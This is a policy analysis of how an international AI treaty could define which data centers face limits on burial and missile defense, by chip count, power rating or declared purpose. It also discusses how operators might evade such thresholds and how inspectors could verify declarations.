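President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first government compute threshold in force, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and owners had to report the location and capacity of any cluster in a single data center that could exceed 10^20 operations per second. The cluster threshold is the closest precedent for a rule about sites, although it required only a report and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order also did not specify a number format. A cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second in the 16-bit format but only about 50,000 in the 8-bit format.

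The current American example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule that took effect on 19 November. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 the bureau had not treated renting out computing power over the internet as an export. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,840 TPP each. The threshold counts only computing power supplied to those customers, so a site with a million chips and no such customers would fall outside it. But the rule does show that a regulator can write a hardware threshold in TPP into binding law.

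The table converts these figures into H100s. The costs are based on a price of about $31,000 per chip, from the estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 H100s cost $500,000 in 2025. They exclude buildings and networks. The power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one kilowatt per chip, to which cooling and networking could add as much as 40 percent.

| Source | Threshold | Effect | H100s | Cost of chips | Power |
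|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a monitored facility | 16 | $500,000 | 16 kW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s | License | 100 | $3 million | 0.1 MW |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 12,000,000 TPP | Export license, for certain customers | 758 | $24 million | 0.8 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | Extra verification | 1,000 | $31 million | 1 MW |
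| Miotti and colleagues | 10^19 FLOP/s | Ban | 10,000 | $310 million | 10 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^20 FLOP/s | Ban on running AI faster | 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 100 MW |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second | Report to government | 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 100 MW |

The highest figure is more than 6,000 times the lowest, largely because the figures serve different aims. The clearest example is 16, because its supporters have published their reasoning.

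### Where the number 16 comes from

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. The limit on hardware is meant to keep anyone from breaking the ban in secret. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the 8-bit format. If a developer achieves half of that, 16 chips do about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could then reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in just over a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24. In the 16-bit format, reaching the ban threshold would take about four years.

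One objection is that a threshold of 16 H100s is far too low. The largest training runs known in late 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 1,000 years. Four times as many chips, with algorithms ten times as efficient, would still need about 25 years. The 16 chips also have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, too little to hold a trillion-weight model, which takes up two terabytes. Since models trained at the larger scale have not caused a catastrophe, it seems excessive to police clusters that could not reproduce them within the life of any treaty.

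MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for a low threshold. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, and MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. Its researchers therefore set the limit below the computation used to train existing models that they do not consider dangerous, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The researchers also expected a year or two to pass before any agreement took effect, during which better algorithms would allow more capable models to be trained with the same computation. They also thought the leading models might already be close to automating AI research.

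These reasons are consistent if the aim is to stop superintelligence altogether. They also answer much of the objection, because the relevant run is 10^24 FLOP, not the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest runs so far. However, MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable" and says it gave ease of monitoring little weight in its choice. Running one continuously for two years would be unprecedented and might attract attention, but a treaty would need a more reliable means of detection.

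### A level for a limit on fortification

All of these thresholds are based on how much computing power would let somebody train a dangerous model. A limit on hardening, which none of them was drafted for, depends instead on a judgment about how much computing power a state would need at one protected site before its rivals had reason to fear for the balance of power.

A line at 16 H100-equivalents would be far too low for this purpose. It would cover Pionen, the colocation bunker under Stockholm, once customers had installed three ordinary AI servers there. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, enough for more than a million clusters of 16. Most of these chips are in much larger clusters, so far fewer sites would be covered, but they would still include universities, hospitals and banks with no strategic importance.

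A better starting point is how long a site would need to match the leading developers. Under the assumptions used above (8-bit numbers and half of peak speed), a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take almost 16 years on 1,000 H100s, about 19 months on 10,000 and about two months on 100,000. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. If that trend has continued since late 2025, a leading run now uses about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish one in under eight months. A site with 10,000 would need more than six years, by which time the leading developers would be far ahead.

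The largest AI campuses now draw close to a gigawatt, and the Stargate UAE cluster will draw a full gigawatt once it is finished. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, a gigawatt can power about 700,000 H100s. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a gigawatt site full of them has the computing power of a million H100s or more. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has about a tenth of the capacity of the largest sites, but its chips alone still cost around $3 billion.

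A treaty with a line at this level would probably cover dozens of sites and perhaps a few hundred. If all 20.2 million chips were H100s in groups of exactly 100,000, there would be 202 groups. The research group Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, has catalogued large facilities that together house about 15 percent of the chips, or some three million, enough for 30 sites of 100,000 H100s. The real number could be higher because newer chips count for more. Most of the sites would belong to large cloud and AI companies that could afford the paperwork.

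A reasonable first proposal is therefore to restrict burial, missile defense and the other listed acts at sites above about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Parties could also require sites to be declared from about 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities of that size if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The draft treaties also have two levels, with operators needing approval well below the threshold for the ban.

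This proposal's weakness is that it relies on the history of training runs. Nobody can show that a buried site with 60,000 H100-equivalents would be harmless, for the same reason that MIRI cannot show that 10^24 FLOP is safe. A party that feared an early intelligence recursion might want the line at 50,000 or 30,000, and no technical argument for the higher figure is strong enough to prove that party wrong. The choice depends partly on how many commercial sites the parties are willing to burden for extra safety.

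### Ways around the line

Operators could stay just below any exact threshold. If it were 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state could bury a site with 95,000 and still comply with the treaty, although the site would be almost as powerful as one at the threshold. Operators respond quickly to such thresholds. On the day the American export rule took effect, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggested that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. The rule partly addresses this by adding together data centers that share resources and balance their workloads, and a treaty would need its own rules for counting connected sites as one.

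Even if the treaty adds sites together, a single site that stops at 95,000 chips would escape the limit. The simplest remedy is to set the threshold well below the level that the parties fear, so that a site just under it doesn't matter much. If they believe that a protected site becomes dangerous at 100,000 chips, they could set the threshold at 50,000. They could also increase the obligations with size, capping the depth of burial at the lower level and applying the full restrictions at the higher one, so that operators gain less by stopping just short of a level. Because satellites can't distinguish 95,000 chips from 105,000, the treaty could presume that the limit applies to sites close to the threshold unless the operator lets inspectors count the chips.

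A facility could also stay below the threshold by using chips that the definition leaves out. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections and the same processing speed. A year later American officials dropped the connection test and relied on measures of processing performance. A treaty should therefore count computing power by what each chip can do, rather than rely on a list of products or a combination of limits that a designer can escape by staying under one of them.

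The definition in *Article II* covers chips designed primarily for AI and may also include other hardware that operators can effectively repurpose. It leaves the details to an unwritten annex. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors from their analysis and leave open whether these could be used to break an agreement. By total processing performance, about three of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards equal one H100, so 100,000 H100-equivalents would take some 300,000 cards. The cards would draw about twice as much power as the H100s and have less memory and slower connections.

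Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that such substitutes are a poor choice, because delays and memory limits make small chips much less useful than their raw speed suggests, and that the largest successful decentralized training run had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. For a frontier model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is well above the level at which Scher and colleagues require approval and half the level at which they impose a ban. The gap therefore matters a good deal for a treaty that limits small training runs, but much less for a limit on fortification, because a cheater would have to buy hundreds of thousands of inferior chips and then bury a larger building. A clause that counted all processors at a site by their performance, with a separate test of memory if necessary, would probably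 close the gap.

A more serious problem is that a state could dig a cavern, line it with concrete, and install power and cooling before adding any chips. A rule based on installed computing power would not cover the site until the chips arrived, when the protection would already be complete. Filling the hall need not take long, since xAI says it began training at its Memphis site 19 days after the first rack arrived in 2024. At that pace, a rival relying on the chip count would have less than three weeks to object before training began.

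The American export rule offers a starting point for a remedy because, as Morrison Foerster explains, it also applies to later changes of use. If chips went abroad for a permitted purpose and the operator later wants to give Chinese companies access above the threshold, the license requirement applies at that point, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. A treaty could similarly forbid combining a protected hall with more than the permitted number of chips, regardless of whether the hall or the chips came first. A state that had already buried a hall could use it for storage, ordinary servers or a small AI cluster, but could not fill it with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

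This rule depends on how well chips are tracked. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would follow each new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. They consider it feasible because few companies make the essential parts. Such a system would alert the parties to a delivery of 20,000 chips to a declared cavern before the hall was full. Without it, they would have to judge the hall by how many chips it could hold, which they could estimate from its power supply and cooling equipment. They may want to judge by capacity anyway, because a state that decided to break the treaty could fill a completed bunker faster than its rivals could agree on a response.

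### How better algorithms move the line

Even a well-chosen threshold becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed falls by a factor of about three each year, and says more recent data suggest a much faster decline. At the slower rate, matching a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take about 33,000 in a year, 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. In a little over two years, the site needed would be too small for outsiders to find reliably.

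Draft treaties deal with this by allowing the limits to be revised. In Aguirre's scheme, an international agency could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could prove that their systems were safe. Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research that produces better algorithms, which would slow the decline. A limit on hardening cannot use that remedy, because it is meant to let both sides continue their AI work in view of each other, and research on algorithms is a large part of that work.

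Whether the computing threshold has to fall over time depends on what the parties fear. If they fear a certain absolute capability, such as AI that can design its own successor, the threshold must fall quickly, in step with the computation needed to reach that capability. But if they fear that a rival will get ahead, the largest sites remain the most important, because they benefit from better algorithms too. A bunker with 11,000 H100-equivalents might in two years do what 100,000 can do today, but by then the open sites would have become more capable too. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about the first state to reach superintelligence, and that state will probably use one of the world's largest clusters. This is a good reason not to lower the threshold as fast as algorithms improve.

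The argument depends on both sides having similar algorithms, but a laboratory that made a large advance in secret could compete from a much smaller site. It also applies only to the race to be first. Once one country had built a superintelligence in the open, another could build one a few years later with a fraction of the hardware, in a bunker that the treaty had never covered.

A reasonable compromise would be to lower the computing-power threshold slightly each year unless both parties agreed to stop. If the threshold were fixed and the parties could only propose changes, either one could block every revision. With an automatic decline, a party that wanted to keep the threshold high would have to persuade the other to agree.

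Lowering the line is harder for a limit on hardening than for a limit on training. If a government reduces the permitted size of a training run, developers can comply with the next run, but an operator that lawfully buried a site with 40,000 H100-equivalents cannot remove the rock when the line falls to 30,000. The treaty could let the operator keep the building and its existing chips but forbid it to add capacity. Even if the line never moved, newer hardware would push other sites over it. If the line were 100,000 H100-equivalents, an operator with 50,000 H100s in a reinforced hall would cross it by replacing them with the same number of B200s, and would have to choose between upgrading and keeping the reinforcement.

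## Could electricity use mark out the covered sites?

A rule that counts chips does not cover a bunker until the operator installs the chips. The power supply comes earlier, because the operator has to buy transformers, bring in a high-voltage line or a gas pipeline, and build a cooling plant before the first rack can run. The size of this equipment roughly indicates how much computing the owner plans to install. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, a study of the data center industry, call megawatts one of the most useful proxies for computing capacity, because operators rarely publish the performance of their hardware.

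Outsiders can estimate a site's power use without going inside. Substations are usually in the open, and the size and number of their transformers indicate how much power they can carry. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so an analyst can count the cooling units to get a second estimate and compare it with the first. Utility records are a third source, since a data center draws a high, steady load, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that using these records requires the utility's cooperation, which a rival state is unlikely to offer unless a treaty requires it.

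### Four figures for one building

The figure in "100-megawatt data center" can refer to any of four measures. The grid connection is the most power the site may take from the public network. The rated IT load is the most power its computers can receive, excluding cooling and other support. Peak draw is the highest consumption the whole site reaches. Average draw is the energy the site uses over a period divided by the length of that period, so a site that uses 700,800 megawatt-hours in a year of 8,760 hours averages 80 megawatts.

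These figures can differ widely. Pilz and Heim report that 10 to 40 percent of a data center's power goes to supporting equipment, mostly cooling and power conversion, although the most efficient sites use only 5 percent. Hardware also rarely runs at full load, and many operators reserve more power than they currently need. The table applies the four measures to three invented sites.

| Invented site | Grid connection | Rated IT load | Peak draw | Average draw |
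|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus with its own gas turbines | 60 MW | 110 MW | 130 MW | 95 MW |
| Cloud data center with room to grow | 120 MW | 80 MW | 75 MW | 55 MW |
| New AI campus, one-quarter full | 200 MW | 150 MW | 45 MW | 35 MW |

Suppose the treaty covers sites above 100 megawatts. If it measures the grid connection, it covers the cloud data center and the new campus but not the training campus. If it measures peak draw, it covers only the training campus, and if it measures average draw, it covers none of the three. If it measures rated IT load, it covers both AI campuses and excludes the cloud data center, which is probably what the parties would want. Rated IT load also suits a limit on construction because designers fix it before the building opens and it does not depend on where the power comes from.

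Rated IT load is harder to see from outside than a grid connection. A 2N site duplicates its whole power system, so an analyst who added up the capacity of all its transformers could credit it with twice its real capacity. Inspectors would need the electrical drawings to determine the rated load.

### What else draws ten megawatts?

Pilz and Heim estimated in July 2023 that the world had about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts, and they were 70 percent confident that the number was between 335 and 1,325. They added up the sites that large technology companies had reported and checked the result against the industry's total power consumption. They expected to have missed many data centers, especially in China and among the smaller ones that companies run for themselves. Only a small fraction of the sites they counted were likely to hold large AI clusters.

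The industry has grown a lot since then. Pilz and Heim thought global capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40 percent a year, even if demand for AI surged. Three years at that rate would multiply capacity by 2.7. If the number of large sites had grown at the same rate, there would now be about 1,400 above 10 megawatts. The real number may be lower, because much of the new capacity is in very large campuses.

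The 2023 estimate for sites above 100 megawatts was 110 to 225 data centers. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) has since identified more than 350 campus projects above that size announced since early 2021. Developers may cancel some of these and have not finished others, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a treaty with a 100-megawatt threshold would have to deal with a few hundred sites, compared with well over a thousand at 10 megawatts.

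Facilities other than data centers also use large, steady amounts of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American government figures for 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The largest reach 500. Aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital or university campuses also run around the clock. An electricity bill for 10 megawatts is therefore weak evidence that the customer is training AI.

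The treaty can exclude smelters and paper mills by covering only buildings that house computers. Cryptocurrency mines are a harder case because they, too, are full of processors and fans. Their specialized chips cannot train an AI model, but their power supply could serve chips that can. Core Scientific, a large American mining company, has been converting some of its mines into AI data centers since 2024. If the definition exempted mines based on their current use, a state could harden a mine first and convert it later. A sounder rule would treat a mine above the threshold like any other data center, even though this would burden some operators who have no interest in AI.

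### Should the treaty track chips instead?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers of a treaty restricting AI development, such as a cap on training runs, should focus on AI chips rather than data centers. Their three reasons carry different weight for a limit on fortification.

They begin with distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over many sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a government could hide each one. They add that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined state could get even a large supply of power from outside the public grid. This is a serious problem for a cap on training, because twenty hidden clusters could together carry out a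 prohibited run. It matters less for a limit on burial and missile defense, because scattering 100,000 chips among twenty ordinary buildings does not make any of the buildings stronger. But dispersal does make the whole project harder to disable, and a power threshold for single sites cannot prevent dispersal.

Scher and Thiergart also argue that chips are closer to what a treaty is meant to regulate. They cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80 percent of data center power went to uses other than AI. A rule about data centers would send inspectors into many buildings that have no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks.

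That percentage has probably fallen. Pilz and Heim estimate that the whole industry used about 45 gigawatts in 2023, mostly for ordinary computing. If ordinary computing has since grown by between zero and 10 percent a year, it now takes 45 to 60 gigawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips, which would need 20 to 28 gigawatts at full power if each draws 1 to 1.4 kilowatts. On these assumptions, a rough calculation puts the non-AI share at about 60 to 75 percent now, though it could be lower because newer chips each draw more power. The share is probably much lower among the largest campuses, many of which companies are building specifically for AI.

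The objection about over-coverage still holds, particularly for a low threshold. But the claim that chips are the real target does not apply well to a limit on fortification, which regulates features of a building, namely the depth of a hall, the strength of its roof and the weapons around it. An operator can truck the chips away in a few days and leave the bunker ready for other chips.

Their remaining reason is that the chip supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories that matter, whereas anyone who can buy a gas turbine can produce electricity. This is a good reason to track chips under any AI treaty, but a record of where the chips went doesn't show how much concrete is above them. Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and construction.

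Power use would work well as the trigger for a limit on fortification. A data center above the power threshold would count as covered even during construction, unless the operator let inspectors confirm that it held few AI chips and return to check again. Ordinary cloud companies could then avoid coverage, while the treaty would cover an empty bunker with 150 megawatts of cooling from the start. Governments would still object to including their military data centers, which they have good reason to bury and guard. They would have to negotiate some form of restricted access for those sites, because completely exempt sites would be an obvious place to hide a training project.

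### How fast a megawatt limit loosens

A fixed number of megawatts supports more computing every year. In 2023, Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server could draw 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. By the method that Pilz and Heim use, a hall with 10 megawatts for its computers could hold:

10,000 kW ÷ 10.2 kW per server × 8 chips per server ≈ 7,800 H100s

If the 10 megawatts had to supply the cooling and other support as well, the number would be between about 4,700 and 7,100.

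Scher and Thiergart cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI chips' performance per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. That is a factor of 4.1 over three years, so the hall would hold about 32,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, and much of the hardware now in use falls short of it. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so ten megawatts would run 83 racks, or about 15,000 H100-equivalents at 180 per rack. A new site in 2026 could therefore hold perhaps two to four times as much computing power as a 2023 site with the same electricity supply.

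The general rule is:

computing power after *t* years = computing power at the start × 1.6^*t*

At this rate, the computing power that fits under a fixed limit doubles about every 18 months. To keep that computing power constant, the parties would have to cut the limit by 37.5 percent a year. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needed about 128 megawatts for its computers in 2023. On the same trend, it would need about 31 megawatts in 2026 and about 12 in 2028. A limit low enough to cover that site in 2028 would also cover many ordinary data centers, since Pilz and Heim put a typical new one at about 20 megawatts in 2023.

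Better chips, like better algorithms, matter less to a state that mainly fears falling behind, because the largest campuses get them too. In 2030, a 100-megawatt site would still have about a tenth of the computing power of a gigawatt campus. In this respect megawatts are better than FLOP/s, because a fixed limit in megawatts keeps covering buildings of the same size relative to the largest ones. A fixed limit in FLOP/s covers smaller and smaller buildings as chips improve.

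That advantage depends on both sides having similar chips. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips from Chinese companies, so a Chinese site probably needs more electricity to do the same work. A common limit of 100 megawatts would then cover some Chinese sites that have less computing power than American sites it leaves out. China could reasonably ask for a higher limit, and the United States could reply that Chinese chips will catch up long before anyone renegotiates the treaty. A limit set in H100-equivalents would avoid this dispute.

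### Laws that already use megawatts

Lawmakers have written several definitions of this kind. In the European Union, operators must report each year on any data center whose installed computers demand more than 500 kilowatts, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide by the European data center association (EUDCA). The reports cover energy, equipment and data traffic. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), are in force. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a public rating for each data center above the same threshold, and it expects the first labels in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). It is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December, as ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data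 centres* (2026) reports.

The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. The UK Government's factsheet *Data centres* explains that operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents to the regulator, Ofcom. The bill is close to passing. The House of Commons considered amendments on 24 November 2026, and the House of Lords is due to take them up on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

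US Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, comes closest to defining an AI site. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed broader AI laws. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", as well as sites with a rated capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or have liquid cooling. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June 2026 (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium in November (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026), but the Sanders bill has not become law.

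The table shows how much computing power a site could run at each threshold if all its electricity went to AI servers. The 2026 column uses the extrapolated factor of 4.1. The actual figures for the American bill would be somewhat lower, because its threshold covers the whole site's electricity use, including cooling.

| Law | Threshold | Duty above it | H100s in 2023 | H100-equivalents in 2026 |
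|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW | Report each year | 390 | 1,600 |
| UK bill | 1 MW | Manage and report security risks | 780 | 3,200 |
| UK bill, in-house sites | 10 MW | Manage and report security risks | 7,800 | 32,000 |
| US moratorium bill | 20 MW, plus dense racks or liquid cooling | No construction or upgrades | 15,700 | 64,000 |

The European and British thresholds are much too low for a limit on fortification, but they were never meant for one. The British bill would do the opposite by requiring operators to protect their sites better. A company in Britain could have a legal duty to strengthen a data center that it had to leave exposed under a treaty. But the bill requires only "appropriate and proportionate" measures, so the company could probably comply with both if the treaty allowed ordinary protection and prohibited only deep burial and missile defense.

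Two other features of the British bill would be harmful in a treaty. The first is the higher threshold for in-house sites. It makes sense for cybersecurity, because an outage at such a site mainly hurts its owner, but a treaty should cover laboratories that train models for their own use. The second is the exclusion of services that Britain's intelligence agencies provide and data centers that handle secret government data. If a treaty had the same exclusion, a state could hand its main AI project to an intelligence agency and then bury it without breaking the treaty.

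The American test for dense racks is more promising. AI servers need far more power per rack than most ordinary ones, so the test should exclude many conventional data centers above 20 megawatts. But operators could evade it. Two H100 servers in one rack draw 20.4 kilowatts, just over the 20-kilowatt limit, while one draws only 10.2. If an operator put a single air-cooled server in each rack and supplied each rack with less than 20 kilowatts, the site would meet neither technical test. It would need more floor space and longer cables, which a government might accept in return for the right to bury it. This would be harder with the newest racks because they depend on liquid cooling. The bill could still cover the site for running AI at scale, but coverage would then depend on the operator's activities rather than the site's equipment.

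### Hiding, understating and splitting the load

Sites that generate their own power are the largest gap in any rule about grid connections. The biggest projects Uptime Intelligence identified among the 2025 proposals are AI campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply. They have commercial reasons to do so. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life, and that companies should be willing to pay at least double the usual price of electricity to avoid it.

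Governments are encouraging the same shift. According to *Data centres*, a briefing for Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), Britain will let "exceptionally strategic" data centers run on-site generators while they wait for a grid connection. In the United States, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source so that households do not pay for them. The bill would also make data centers disclose their current and future utility use, according to Newsweek. A private power plant will so become even weaker evidence of secrecy than it is now. The treaty should count the power available to the computers from every source, and each party should declare both the generators and the grid connections at its covered sites.

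An industrial site can hide a data center's electricity use by running it through the site's existing meter. If a smelter draws 500 megawatts, a 50-megawatt data hall inside the same fence adds only a tenth to the site's electricity use, and the owner could offset that increase by cutting metal production. Utility records would then show no change. The parties could require a separate meter for any large computer hall, but this helps only after someone has declared or discovered the hall. The cooling plant is a better clue, because computers need different cooling equipment from a smelter.

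Operators can also understate the rating. The British factsheet describes rated IT load as the power supply to installed equipment "during normal operation", while the law firm Foot Anstey's summary, *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*, describes it as the maximum power available to that equipment. The two figures differ greatly for a half-empty hall. A treaty should use the maximum, because "normal operation" would also let an operator cap the power of its chips during an inspection and remove the cap afterwards.

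Even the maximum can understate a site's capacity if the site has spare equipment. A 2N data center with two 60-megawatt power systems is rated at 60 megawatts because the second system is a backup. Since AI training can do without much backup, the operator could use both systems at once. With enough cooling, the site would then run 120 megawatts of chips, twice what the treaty recorded. Inspectors could prevent this by rating AI halls on the most that all their power and cooling equipment could support together. Bank and hospital data centers with heavy backup would look larger under this rule, but a chip count would exempt them.

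Finally, a developer could divide a campus among several meters, each below the limit. The US Senate bill would treat contiguous, adjacent or otherwise connected sites as one data center if the same entity owns, operates or controls them. Three neighboring halls of 40 megawatts each with one owner would count as 120 megawatts, however many meters they had. The rule is weaker if three unrelated landlords own the halls and rent them to the same AI company, because each landlord could claim to be the owner and operator of a separate site. A treaty could close this gap by also counting neighboring halls that serve the same customer as one site.

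## Could the declared purpose of a site decide whether it is covered?

Thresholds based on chip count or power rating would also cover sites that no rival has reason to fear. A campus that runs a chatbot for hundreds of millions of customers can draw as much electricity as one that trains the next frontier model, meaning a model at or near the leading edge of capability. The parties could try to separate the two by requiring the owner of every site above a certain size to declare its purpose. The limit on burial, missile defense and the other listed acts would then apply only to sites that develop frontier models. Owners who only run finished models, store data or forecast the weather could protect their buildings as they liked.

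A rule based on declared purpose comes closest to the distinction Hendrycks and colleagues drew between destabilizing projects and consumer services, and it would exempt most cloud companies. But it would also give states a reason to lie, because a state that wanted a bunker for its main AI project would only have to call it an inference site. The rule can work only if outsiders can check whether a site is used for training or inference.

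### How much of AI development is inference?

Until about 2024, most of the computing for a new model went into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. Pretraining is fairly distinctive because it uses tens of thousands of chips, connected by fast links and working in sync for months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how laboratories then shifted to reinforcement learning, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. In reinforcement learning, a pretrained model tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

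The attempts are inference, and they take up much of the chips' time. For a model with *N* weights, producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 2*N* FLOP, and learning from it takes about 6*N*. But chips run much less efficiently when they produce text one token at a time. Suppose they reach 40 percent of peak speed while learning and 5 to 10 percent while generating. The time for each step is proportional to its FLOP divided by its efficiency:

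generating: 2*N* ÷ (0.05 to 0.10) = 20*N* to 40*N*

learning: 6*N* ÷ 0.40 = 15*N*

On these assumptions, generating attempts takes 57 to 73 percent of the time, and more if the developer discards attempts from which the model learns nothing. A developer could also put the two steps in different buildings. The building that only generated attempts would look much like a chatbot company's, except that new weights would arrive more often.

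Laboratories divide their computing in different ways. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving customers. Most of the research money went to experiments and unreleased models. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model and about 147,000 more, or about 5 percent of that, to turn V3 into R1. In July 2025, xAI said it had used roughly as much computing for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining.

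The public evidence for 2026 is less direct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from OpenAI's measurements that its pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onward. A treaty that defined frontier development as pretraining would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Covering reinforcement learning as well would require looking inside inference sites.

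Automated AI research makes the distinction harder still because it runs mostly on inference. The AI agents need not change any weights at their own site, because another site can test their results. Even with one agent per chip, 100,000 H100s would run far more researchers than any laboratory employs. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Strategists who fear an intelligence recursion are worried about this work, and an owner could do it at a site truthfully declared "inference only".

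### How inspectors could check a declaration

Suppose that the parties settle on a definition anyway. The operator would keep a register of every job, with the chips that ran it, the hours it took and its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, divides the checking of known data centers into two tasks. Verifiers have to confirm that the declared work happened as described, and they have to confirm that the site had no capacity left over for anything else. (Sites that nobody declares are a separate problem.)

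*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, calls the second task "compute accounting". A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. With 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed, as assumed earlier, a leading training run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP needs about 556 million chip-hours. If verifiers can account for 90 percent of the site's time, the remaining 7.2 million chip-hours a month would take more than six years to add up to such a run. Even loose accounting would therefore rule out a secret pretraining run at the frontier. Reinforcement learning is easier to hide. If it took 5 percent as much computing as pretraining, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, the unaccounted chip-hours would be enough in about four months.

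Inspectors can already partly check a site's declared use by visiting, counting chips, comparing the cabling with that use and installing cameras to make sure no chips leave. Baker and colleagues also consider interviews and whistleblower programs nearly ready, because neither needs new technology. A false declaration about a large site would involve many engineers, any of whom might talk. But what interviews and whistleblower programs revealed would depend on how many people knew the truth and how loyal they were, and a government could staff its most important project with people it trusted.

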